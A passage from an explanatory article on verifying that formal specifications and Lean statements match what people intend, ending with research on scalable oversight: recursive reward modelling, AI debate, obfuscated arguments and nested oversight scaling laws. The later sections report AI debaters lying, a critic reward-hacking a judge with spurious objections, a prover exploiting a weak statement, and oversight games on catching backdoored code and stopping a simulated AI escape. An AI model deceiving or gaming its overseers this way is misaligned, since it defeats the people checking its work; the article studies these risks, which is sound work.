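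Even if the references were corrected, some entries could still be read in more than one way. For the 80 entries with sound references, Claude produced a specification judged valid in 78 cases but proved equivalence in only 65. In two entries, the reference accepted the output in any order, while the generated specifications required it to keep the order of the input. The same question came up with [4,3,1], and relying on a single reference means choosing the answer for the user.

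Another task asks for a root of a polynomial. The description does not mention approximation, so the models specified an exact root. But the benchmark requires the answer to be a fraction, and the real root of a polynomial such as x³ + 2 is not one. The reference avoids this by accepting a root within a fixed tolerance, which nobody could have worked out from the description.

Sosso and colleagues tried to close the gap by asking Claude for every acceptable reading of 105 entries. It wrote 290 specifications, of which only 15 matched a reference. When they gave the agents examples, test cases and advice on writing specifications, Claude's valid specifications rose from 147 to 157, but the number proved equivalent to the references fell from 59 to 56.

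The evidence for the second column of the earlier table, that about half the references were wrong, is much stronger than the evidence for the first, that models got nearly every specification right. Lean checked the proofs behind the second column. The first depends largely on the agents' own judgement, since a fresh copy of the model that wrote a specification also decided whether it was valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work, but the CLEVER team reviewed only the faults in the benchmark, which did not establish that the generated specifications were right. Later attempts to write programs sometimes exposed faults in specifications that had passed the earlier comparison.

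The other two agents, GPT-5.4 and Kimi, provide some independent support for the faults the audit found. Between them, they attributed a fault to the reference in 77 of the 81 entries the audit counts as flawed, including one where the fault lay in a supplied definition. GPT-5.4 also faulted eight references that the audit counts as sound, five of which were among the 13 with a second defensible reading. The agents agreed well on which references had faults, but less well on whether a difference was an error or a legitimate choice.

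### Translating the statement back into English

Most people who need a specification have no reference to compare it with, but they do have their original request. They can use a round trip, in which a model translates the formal statement back into English and someone compares the translation with the request.

Midspiral, a group that builds tools for verified programming with AI, released one such tool in February 2026 under the name claimcheck. The announcement by fernanda, in *New open tool*, describes its target as "the intent gap" between what a proof guarantees and what someone wanted it to guarantee. The documentation on Socket's *claimcheck* page sets out the procedure:

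1. Someone pairs each English requirement with a *lemma*, a statement for Dafny to prove, that is supposed to guarantee it.
2. One model translates the lemmas into English without seeing the requirements.
3. A second model compares each translation with its requirement and marks the pair "confirmed" or "disputed".

Hiding the requirement matters because it could influence how the model describes the assertion. A model given only `len(set(numbers)) == len(set(result))` should write that the result has as many distinct values as the input, which is a different condition from "remove every number that occurs more than once". A model that had read the requirement might write that the assertion removes duplicates, and the comparison would then miss the difference.

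The developers tested claimcheck on 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas, eight of which they had deliberately made wrong. Some of the wrong lemmas were true of any program, and others guaranteed less than the requirement or covered fewer cases. The normal procedure gave the right verdict in 104 of 108 judgements (96.3%) over three runs. Accuracy was 86.1% when one model did both steps in a single prompt that told it to translate first, and 69.4% when the coding agent Claude Code received everything at once.

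A tool that confirmed every pair would have scored 28 out of 36, or 78%, so the last arrangement did worse than no check at all. The 96.3% also doesn't show how many wrong lemmas claimcheck missed, which a user would want to know. It missed 4 out of 24 if all four errors were wrong lemmas that it confirmed, and none if they were all false alarms. According to the documentation, the improvement came from hiding the requirement, but the arrangements also differed in their models and prompts, so the test cannot isolate that effect.

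A later version, Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck*, applies the idea to ordinary functions. The developer writes an English contract beside the formal conditions, and the tool checks whether the two match.

### A third translation, and what it tests

In claimcheck, a model makes the final comparison between two English texts. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, adds another translation so that the comparison can be made formally. (*Autoformalization* is machine translation from plain language into formal notation.) A model translates a rule into logic, the logic into English, and that English back into logic. Each call has no memory of the others. A solver then searches for a situation in which one of the two formulas is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

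This method was tested on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. When a rule failed, a model decided which translation had gone wrong first. The system repaired that translation, repeated any later steps and checked again, up to three times.

As an independent measure, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model compare each original rule with its English back-translation. They counted a rule as having *drifted* if the model classed the two as unrelated or contradictory.

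| Rules | Model | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair | Drift among equivalent rules | Drift among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

In every row of the results, drift was less common among the rules that passed, so passing is some evidence of faithfulness. But across all the repair methods compared, about 16% of the rules that passed had still drifted, against 28% of those that failed. The drift measure is unreliable on legal text, partly because the kind of model it uses tends to rely on overlapping words.

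The two formulas can also agree when both are wrong, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the first translation drops a condition from a traffic rule. An accurate English version of that formula leaves the condition out too, and an accurate third translation reproduces the formula, so the solver reports that the two are equivalent. If the second and third translations were always perfect, every rule would pass, however bad the first translation was. Catching the missing condition requires comparing the English back-translation with the original rule, as claimcheck does.

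The link with drift may exist because a rule that is hard to translate once is usually hard to translate again. Amrollahi and colleagues found 26 rules that none of their repair methods could fix. Typical causes were exceptions, nested conditions, thresholds that depended on something else, and concepts that their formal vocabulary had no term for.

The rise in agreement after repair does not necessarily mean that the original formal statements improved. Claude attributed 55% of the traffic failures and 60% of the wildlife failures to the third translation, and repairing that translation leaves the original formal statement unchanged. If Claude was right, many of the failures were false alarms caused by the check.

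GPT-5.2 had trouble deciding which version was at fault. It blamed the first translation about 85% of the time for traffic rules and 96% for wildlife rules. When Amrollahi and colleagues dropped the instruction to examine the steps in order and stop at the first error, these figures fell to 9% and 16% on the same formulas. When Claude made the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, agreement after repair rose to 90.7% for traffic rules and 94.7% for wildlife rules.

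### Code, description and annotations

A verified program has code, formal *annotations* such as preconditions and postconditions, and usually a description. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compares all three with each other. In five of its six checks, GPT-4 reconstructs one version from another, and the tool tests whether the reconstruction matches the existing version.

| Starting from | Clover's check | Means of comparison |
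|---|---|---|
| Code | The code satisfies the annotations | Dafny proof |
| Annotations | GPT-4 writes new code from them | Run both programs on a set of inputs |
| Annotations | GPT-4 writes a new description from them | GPT-4 compares the descriptions |
| Description | GPT-4 writes new annotations from it | Dafny proof of equivalence |
| Description | GPT-4 writes new code from it | Run both programs on a set of inputs |
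| Code | GPT-4 writes a new description from it | GPT-4 compares the descriptions |

Clover accepts the program only if all six checks succeed. GPT-4 has up to three attempts at each reconstruction, for example to correct code that does not compile.

The second check catches annotations that are too weak. The code that keeps one copy of each number provably satisfies the condition that the input and output have the same number of distinct values. But a model given only that condition could write a program that returns the list unchanged. For [1,2,3,2,4], the two programs would give different outputs, and Clover would reject the annotations.

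Sun and colleagues tested Clover on textbook-level Dafny programs they designed by hand. Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. On MBPP-DFY-50, a separate set of human-written programs, it accepted 89% of the correct programs and found six incorrect ones.

These results are encouraging, but people designed the faulty examples by hand, so there was no particular reason to expect GPT-4 to reproduce the same faults when it reconstructed a missing version. In ordinary use, GPT-4 might write the code and annotations itself, then reconstruct them from the same description and misread it the same way each time. Some of the specifications in the collection also simply restate the program's algorithm, so they are a poor second version of it.

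Clover also assumes that each of the three versions determines a single result for every input, but the description "Remove duplicates" does not. If the code and the annotations both require one copy of each number, and GPT-4 reads the description the same way, all six checks could succeed even though the programmer wanted [1,3,4].

### Adding something from the user

One example from the programmer would break that agreement, because she did not get it from the model. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) shows how a single example can expose an error even in an unfinished specification. In its puzzle, a player places a bomb on a grid to destroy walls. The user's example uses a one-cell grid and gives (1,1) as the right position. If a model writes a rule that counts positions from 0, the only valid position is (0,0). A solver finds that the rule contradicts the example before the model has formalized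 what the bomb does.

When two versions disagree, a tool can also try to repair them. Mirchev, Costea and colleagues (2024), in *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models*, call their method *program-proof co-evolution*. Their tool, ProofRover, takes any two of code, a specification and tests, or all three, and does not assume that any of them is correct. It proceeds as follows:

1. It extracts logical facts from each version.
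2. It puts the facts on which the versions agree into the *hard intent*, which the repair must preserve. The remaining facts form the *soft intent*, which the repair may change.
3. It changes the soft intent, as little as possible, until the versions are consistent and Dafny can verify the program.
4. It translates the resulting specification into English for the developer to inspect.

The example is a program that finds the position of the first odd number in a list. The code returns −1 when there is no odd number, but the specification always requires the number at the returned position to be odd. In both versions, every number before the returned position is even. ProofRover keeps that condition but restricts it to positions inside the list. It also weakens the other requirement, so that the number at the returned position must be odd only if that position is inside the list.

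Deleting both requirements would also end the disagreement, but the specification would then be vacuous. To guard against this, Mirchev and colleagues let the developer mark tests as trusted, which makes them part of the hard intent. If the expected output of a trusted test for [2,2,4] is −1, ProofRover adds a requirement to return −1 whenever all the numbers are even. If the expected output is −3, the tool changes both the code and the specification. Either repair would make the versions agree, so the tool uses the developer's test to choose between them.

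Mirchev and colleagues report that ProofRover increases the share of generated programs that Dafny can verify. That share measures agreement between versions, and a specification that is too weak can also increase it. In their example, the weakened specification's requirements apply only to positions inside the list, so a program that returned −1 for every list would satisfy them. It would also satisfy the requirement added for lists of even numbers. A trusted test that expects a position of at least 0 for [2,3,4] would expose the problem, if the developer thought to include it.

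## Trying to satisfy the statement in the wrong way

The developer using ProofRover may never think of the test that exposes a program returning −1 for every list. Someone can instead deliberately look for such programs by taking the statement literally, finding the easiest way to satisfy it, and showing the result to the person who wanted the program.

One bad result is enough to prove the statement incomplete. The person can judge the result in front of her without a full account of what she wants, and judging is easy when the result is absurd. Smith's programmer discovered by accident that 1 and 14 satisfied his specification for factoring 14. A deliberate search would have found the same answer before he wrote a proof.

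The search can also look for behaviour that the statement rejects but the person would accept. In both cases a computer has only the statement to work from, so it cannot tell that a result is wrong. It can find suspicious results, such as a statement that nothing satisfies or a one-line solution to a famous problem, but a person has to recognise the error.

### Mechanical tests

A *satisfiability test* looks for at least one behaviour that meets the statement. CLEVER's reference specification for remainders, which is impossible to satisfy, would have failed it. But passing the test means little. Suppose a server must answer every request at the next moment, and must never answer at the moment after a request. These rules conflict whenever a request arrives, but they pass the test because a server that never receives a request obeys both. The test reveals the conflict only if someone adds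 a rule requiring at least one request.

A similar problem arises when engineers check a system against a single rule. In temporal logic, "every request is answered" is

```
G (request → F answer)
```

Without time intervals, G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". If the system never receives a request, the formula is true whatever the system does about answers, so a model checker (a program that examines all the behaviours a system can have) reports success.

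Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM showed in 1997 how to detect such *vacuous* passes automatically. The tool replaces part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and runs the check again. Here it replaces "F answer" with "false":

```
G (request → false)
```

The harder formula holds only if there is never a request. If the system satisfies it too, the part about answers made no difference, so the original formula held vacuously. If a request arrives in even one possible behaviour, the harder formula fails, and the original formula's truth depended on the answers.

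Beer and colleagues reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. Every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the design's environment, and the engineers still had to find out which. Beer and colleagues' method covered a limited class of formulas, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended it to a much larger one in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (1999). Both groups also wanted the tool to give engineers an *interesting witness* to inspect, which is a behaviour in which the formula holds for a non-trivial reason. For the server, this would be a run in which a request arrives and is answered.

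Besides replacing part of a specification with "false", a tool can change a number or drop a condition and check whether the system still passes. A program that always returns an empty list passes the earlier assertion that every returned number occurs once in the input. It still passes if the tool changes "once" to "seven times", because an empty list contains no numbers to count. This shows the programmer that the assertion never had anything to test. The altered specification has to demand something new, though. A program that always finishes within 10 seconds also finishes within 20, so raising the limit from 10 to 20 tells the programmer nothing.

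The natural way to test a statement meant to be true in every case, such as a theorem, is a *counterexample search*. A tool looks for values that meet all the theorem's conditions but make its conclusion false. A single counterexample shows that the theorem, as written, is wrong.

### Defects in Lean benchmarks

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports tests like these on five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to compare theorem provers. Including forks and corrected releases, the tests covered 13 versions and about 10,000 problems. The counterexample checker tries small values, such as whole numbers from −10 to 10. The vacuity checker tries to derive a contradiction from a theorem's conditions.

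Other checkers look for places where Lean's arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. One problem in the FormalMath collection compares two sets of numbers. M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, and N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b. The correct answer is that N contains all of M and also the number 1. In the Lean statement, b² − 4b becomes 0 whenever it should be negative:

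| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in the Lean statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

Lean's version of N therefore lacks the number 2, which M contains. The statement makes a true answer false, with a = 1 as a counterexample.

The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a certificate that a machine can check. The rest are warnings that a person has to read, such as one about a division where the checker could not prove that the divisor was never 0. Neither number is an error rate. Several of the 13 versions contain the same problems, so one fault can count more than once. Of the findings, 199 were axioms in a single collection, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover could cite it instead of solving the problem. This is a serious defect, but it is different from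 a false or vacuous statement.

An earlier version of the CombiBench collection contained a vacuous statement. The problem concerned an infinite word that repeats itself, and N was the length of its shortest repeating block. To express "shortest", the Lean statement required that the word not repeat after N′ letters for any N′ smaller than N. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged, so every word "repeats" after 0 letters and no word could meet the conditions. A model derived this contradiction and, because anything follows from a contradiction, finished the proof without using anything about repeating words. Restricting N′ to values above 0 fixes the statement.

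Defects of this kind can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults and corrected them by hand. Two provers solved none of the faulty versions, which were impossible to prove, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Weakened statements can raise scores instead, and the pass rates of the provers the team tested fell on a corrected version of another collection, ProofNet. An average score can hide both effects if they partly cancel.

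### Review, test lemmas and provers in Formal Conjectures

Testing small values and looking for simple contradictions finds only shallow errors. Google DeepMind uses much stronger searchers on a collection of Lean statements from research mathematics, described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). Of the 7,559 statements, 1,642 are open problems. These are hard to state correctly because people usually notice a missing condition while writing a proof, and nobody has a proof of an open problem.

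The project relies first on people. Someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review each contribution, and outside specialists audited the general setup and the initial problems before the first release in May 2025. Most of the recent contributors write their statements with AI tools, and reviewers use language models to compare the Lean statement with the source.

Contributors also write *test lemmas*, small facts that ought to be true if a new definition is right. One definition was supposed to pick out the polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. Every polynomial has coefficient 0 for all powers above its degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition, and any conjecture about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" would have been vacuous. Trying to prove a test lemma that x + 1 has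 odd coefficients would reveal the mistake at once. The collection has 2,144 such tests, and people or machines have proved about 98% of them.

Automated provers such as DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly try to prove and disprove the statements. When people inspect the results, they mostly find *misformalizations*, formal statements that do not capture the intended meaning. For example, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft of Erdős problem 918, which helped show that the old sources disagreed about a condition.

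The project has corrected 291 misformalizations and sorts them into three levels. At the translation level, the informal text is accurate and explicit, and the person or model writing the Lean made the mistake. At the underspecified level, the text is accurate but leaves something out. At the source level, the text does not express what its author meant.

| Level | Kind of error | Corrected | Share | Example |
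|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | 3% | Misplaced parentheses |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | 35% | The definition of odd coefficients |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | 48% | A condition in the text is missing from the Lean |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | 8% | The text leaves "for large enough N" unsaid |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | 5% | A condition changed as people repeated it |
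| Source | Mathematical | 1 | 0.3% | Erdős problem 728 |

About 87% of the corrected errors arose in translation. A Lean expert can correct most of these by comparing the two texts. The other 13% need someone who knows the mathematics, because a faithful translation would reproduce the error. The true share of this second kind may be higher, since the table includes only errors that somebody found.

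### Four Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. Problem 7 is about *residue classes*. The class "1 modulo 3" contains the whole numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, such as 1, 4 and 7. A *covering system* is a finite set of such classes that together contain every whole number. For example, these classes form one:

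- 0 modulo 2
- 0 modulo 3
- 1 modulo 4
- 5 modulo 6
- 7 modulo 12

The question is whether a covering system can have only odd moduli, all different from each other.

A version submitted to Formal Conjectures in pull request 3422 allowed the modulus 1. Every whole number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 1, so the class "0 modulo 1" contains all of them. Since 1 is odd, this single class satisfied the statement. A reader can see that it does not answer Erdős's question without knowing any theory of covering systems.

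*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the problem with the extra condition that the moduli be greater than 1, which closes this loophole. There would be another if the definition of a covering system did not require different moduli, because the classes 0, 1 and 2 modulo 3 would then cover every integer using only the odd modulus 3. Someone who repairs a statement after one bad solution therefore has to search again for other loopholes.

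Problem 728 had a fault in the informal text. It concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The task is to find a, b and n such that

a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!

In addition, a and b must each exceed a given fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than C log n for a given constant C. Setting a = b = n makes both products equal to n! × n!, and for large n all the other conditions hold too. The original text set no upper limit on a + b, so even a perfect translation of it would have allowed this trivial solution. The corrected version also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, for a second constant C′ larger than C, which excludes the trivial solution once n is large.

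Problem 978 needed several repairs. It concerns a polynomial f of degree k, with whole-number coefficients, that does not factor. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it. An invented example shows what can go wrong:

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8

This polynomial has degree 5 and does not factor, so the relevant power is 3. The product of any five consecutive whole numbers has enough factors of 2 to be a multiple of 8. Every value of f is therefore divisible by 8, which is 2³, so no value qualifies. The answer is "no", but for a reason unrelated to what Erdős was asking. According to *Formal Conjectures*, several attempts to write the problem in Lean led Bloom's site to add conditions. The degree must be above 3 and not a power of two, and no (k − 2)th power of a prime may divide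 every value of f. The last condition rules out the example.

Accounts of what happened with problem 124 still differ. Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement to Aristotle, an AI prover, which proved it. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but that the proof did not use it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. These reports can both be true. Because the proof doesn't use the extra hypothesis, it also proves the statement without it, which removes one difference between the Lean statement and the informal text. But the informal text may itself be weaker than what Erdős wanted. He published easier and harder versions of the question, and the proof settles an easier one, but he is no longer alive to say which he cared about.

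### Fixing the statement before anyone has a proof

Someone who writes the formal statement after finding a proof can easily choose a reading that fits the proof, perhaps without noticing. Others then have to argue about the statement and the proof together. If other people reviewed the statement before the proof was found, the claimant had no chance to adjust it. People can still object that the statement is wrong, but they can do so before they know who will benefit.

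Three announcements in 2026 used this. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Another was a solution to the Hopf problem, which concerns whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. In both cases, formal proofs confirmed the claim against a statement already in Formal Conjectures.

The third was OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, the subject of a million-dollar prize. OpenAI used the project's existing Lean statement and changed only technical details such as imports and notation. The prize's official text lists four alternatives, and OpenAI's result establishes two of them, both for a fluid under an external force. Some mathematicians may care more about a fluid without an external force, but the official text was written long before the proof, so OpenAI could not have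 written the alternatives to suit its result.

FrontierMath Erdős, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the same idea to a whole set of problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Epoch took the statements of 50 from Formal Conjectures. A machine wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each of these against the original problem. Where the original wording could be read in several ways, he chose the reading that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

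An AI system must prove the fixed statement or its negation. A program called Comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly that statement, with unchanged definitions and no added axioms. The remaining errors could still come from faults in the proof checker, like those found in Lean's kernel in the summer, or from faults in the statements.

Adamczewski and Bloom recount an earlier experiment that shows why the choice of statements matters. A DeepMind system attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures and resolved nine. These came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. In problem 741, for instance, the word "density" had several readings. The system disproved one and proved another, while a third remains open. All of these statements existed beforehand, but nobody had decided which would count as the problem.

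Naming a reviewer also tells people whose judgement they are relying on. Bloom knows these problems as well as anyone, but a statement can be wrong because of a detail of Lean that a mathematician overlooks. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts and are looking for more expert reviewers, and that the 18 new statements may contain errors. The 50 older statements have had more scrutiny, though any error in them carries over to FrontierMath Erdős.

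### When the search finds nothing

After the release of Formal Conjectures, its maintainers audited a frozen sample of 100 statements. Half were research problems with known solutions, and the rest were tests, textbook results and other supporting facts. The maintainers found 14 statements that did not faithfully express their source, a count they treat as a minimum.

| Effect of the error | Statements | What a perfect prover could turn up |
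|---|---|---|
| A slightly different problem, at least as hard | 7 | Nothing unusual |
| Impossible to prove as written | 4 | A disproof, if the statement is false |
| Weaker than the intended claim | 3 | A proof, perhaps a suspiciously short one |

Suppose a perfect prover exposed every fault in the last two rows and people removed those seven statements. Seven of the remaining 93 would still be unfaithful, so the share of unfaithful statements would fall from 14% to about 8%. The remaining errors do not make a statement absurdly easy or impossible to prove, so neither success nor failure in proving it would arouse suspicion. Someone would have to compare each statement with its source to find them.

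Real provers also miss errors that a perfect one would find. AlphaProof tried the same 100 statements ten times at each of two effort levels and never disproved one, although four were unprovable. Those runs used modest computing power, and a stronger prover might have done better. An unsuccessful search is evidence only against the kinds of fault that the prover would probably have found with that much effort.

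Failed attempts are sometimes strong evidence that a statement has no easy loophole. Epoch spent over $220,000 on attempts by a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra at the 68 Erdős conjectures. The model resolved five in at least one attempt, and the cheapest success cost $47 and took five hours. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 and resolved none. It would very likely have found a loophole like the class modulo 1, so those 56 statements are probably not trivial. They could still differ from what Erdős meant and be just as hard.

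The same progress makes successes harder to interpret. When provers could not solve serious open problems, a quick proof of one was a strong sign that the statement was wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 problems as solved as of 29 October 2026, either in Epoch's own runs or by others, so a proof may now be a real discovery.

In Problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even though every finite part of it was very close to needing only two. GPT-6 Astra disproved the Lean statement in all six attempts. A loophole in the statement might produce the same result, so someone has to follow the argument to find out whether there is one. Adamczewski and Bloom outline it in ordinary mathematical language. If the finite parts are close enough to needing two colours, the proof builds a colouring of the whole graph with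 three, without relying on an empty case or a quirk of Lean's arithmetic.

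## AI judges layered on one another

Mathematicians can still follow GPT-6 Astra's argument about Problem 74, but a proof of ten thousand pages or a program with millions of lines may be too long for anyone to follow. Several proposals for such cases accept that every check needs another. They have AI systems do the early checks and try to make each check easier than the one before, until a person can do the last one. Each checker in these proposals has a narrower task than the one before, whereas Gumbau Mezquita's argument requires every supervisor to be fully general.

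### Training each judge with help from the previous one

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed *recursive reward modelling*. A reward model is a program that learns from a person's feedback to score what an AI system does, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score highly. The recursive version works like this:

1. The user judges a first agent, A₁, on a task simple enough to judge unaided. These verdicts train a reward model, which trains A₁.
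2. A₁ helps the user judge a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. It might summarise A₂'s work or check part of it.
3. A₂ helps the user judge A₃, and so on.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing the novel, and the user can train each helper separately.

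The user judges the work at every level, but those judgments cover a smaller share of it as the tasks grow. The method depends on the assumption that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues point out that this fails for yes/no questions, since checking a "yes" can be as hard as working out the answer. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

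Together, the helpers must also check every aspect of the result, because the next agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Dividing up the checking of a specification risks leaving such a gap. For example, three AI helpers that each check one clause could all pass the assertion about shared values that misled most of Kaufman and Murali's programmers.

### Debate and the single disputed step

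In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI agents argue in front of a human judge. Each agent answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winning agent. To save human time, the researchers expected a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates.

Their central claim is that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must say how many are in each half of the range. At least one of those figures is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, Alice and Bob disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

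Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge has to read. In their version, Alice carries out a whole computation on a circuit of simple logic gates and writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates this takes at most

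log₂ s + 3

bits, so 23 bits are enough for a circuit of about a million gates.

In both examples, everyone already agrees on the question. The proof in *Debate is efficient with your time* concerns a fixed function that both debaters and the judge know, and that function is a specification in the sense used here. A debate over whether a statement matches somebody's intent ends differently. Suppose Alice defends the assertion that the input and output of "remove duplicates" must have equally many distinct values. Bob replies that it accepts the output [1,2,3,4] for the input [1,2,3,2,4]. Alice agrees, and says the programmer wanted that output. They have narrowed the dispute to one example as quickly as they did with the primes, but no calculation can settle it. The programmer can settle it in a few seconds, while an AI judge in her place would have to guess.

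### Arguments too tangled to refute

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can always find the false half. In an experiment that Beth Barnes described in 2020, debaters often could not find the false part of an argument. Lying can be easier than refuting a lie, because a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but cannot locate it. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

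Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules to deal with this. Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob now only has to give the probability that each is true, rather than find the false one. Alice then has to pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. An obfuscated argument therefore no longer helps the debater who made it.

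The new rules also defeat some honest arguments. Suppose a correct argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold. If Bob gives each step a 99% chance, the chance that they all hold is only about 37%. Alice would have to show that 99% is too low for a step that is certain, and the difference may be too small to prove. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. An honest Bob can still beat a false argument that is unstable.

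The main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error because the preprint defined stability by conditional probabilities (the chance of one subclaim given others). Three researchers found the error, corrected the definition and joined as co-authors on the July 2026 version.

### Experiments with weaker judges

In the first test of debate, Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

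When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were scattered over many digits. Debate removed most of these errors, and the lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater had no way to show that part of an 8 was missing.

Experiments with language have given mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not improve people's accuracy on questions about long stories. In later experiments, debate helped more when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

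By 2026 researchers were using debate to train models, which is a harder test because the models learn whatever wins. That can include *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate kept the judge's performance from declining during training and raised the answering model's best accuracy. It also describes another 2026 experiment, on mathematics, in which the answers improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate worked better than consultancy or judging the answer alone.

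It is less certain that an AI system can replace the human judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people revised mistaken verdicts after hearing a debate, but weaker models did not. If that holds generally, a model judging in place of people would not correct its mistakes in this way, which is part of what makes debate work.

### Nested oversight in numbers

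In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a whole chain of overseers would succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in a game should win one match in 11.

In *nested* oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more opportunities to fail.

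Suppose the final model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and that a point of general strength is worth a point in the game. These figures are invented, but the formula is that of Engels and colleagues:

| Advantage of an overseer against an equally strong opponent | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 24% × 24% ≈ 6% |
| 400 points | 50% | 76% × 76% ≈ 58% |

Dividing the gap helps only if the task already gives the overseer an advantage, which is another form of the assumption Leike and colleagues make.

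For each real game, Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimates were:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

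The estimate for debate is by far the highest, but it is hardly better than chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would score 50% in debate and almost nothing in the other games. Engels and colleagues tested the models only on single steps. They calculated the results for towers from curves fitted to those tests, assuming that the steps are independent. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers told them to deceive, so current systems could score higher or lower. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better in debate while stronger debaters gained almost nothing, so a good judge may still judge correctly when a debater is very persuasive.

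### Four checkers with the same blind spot

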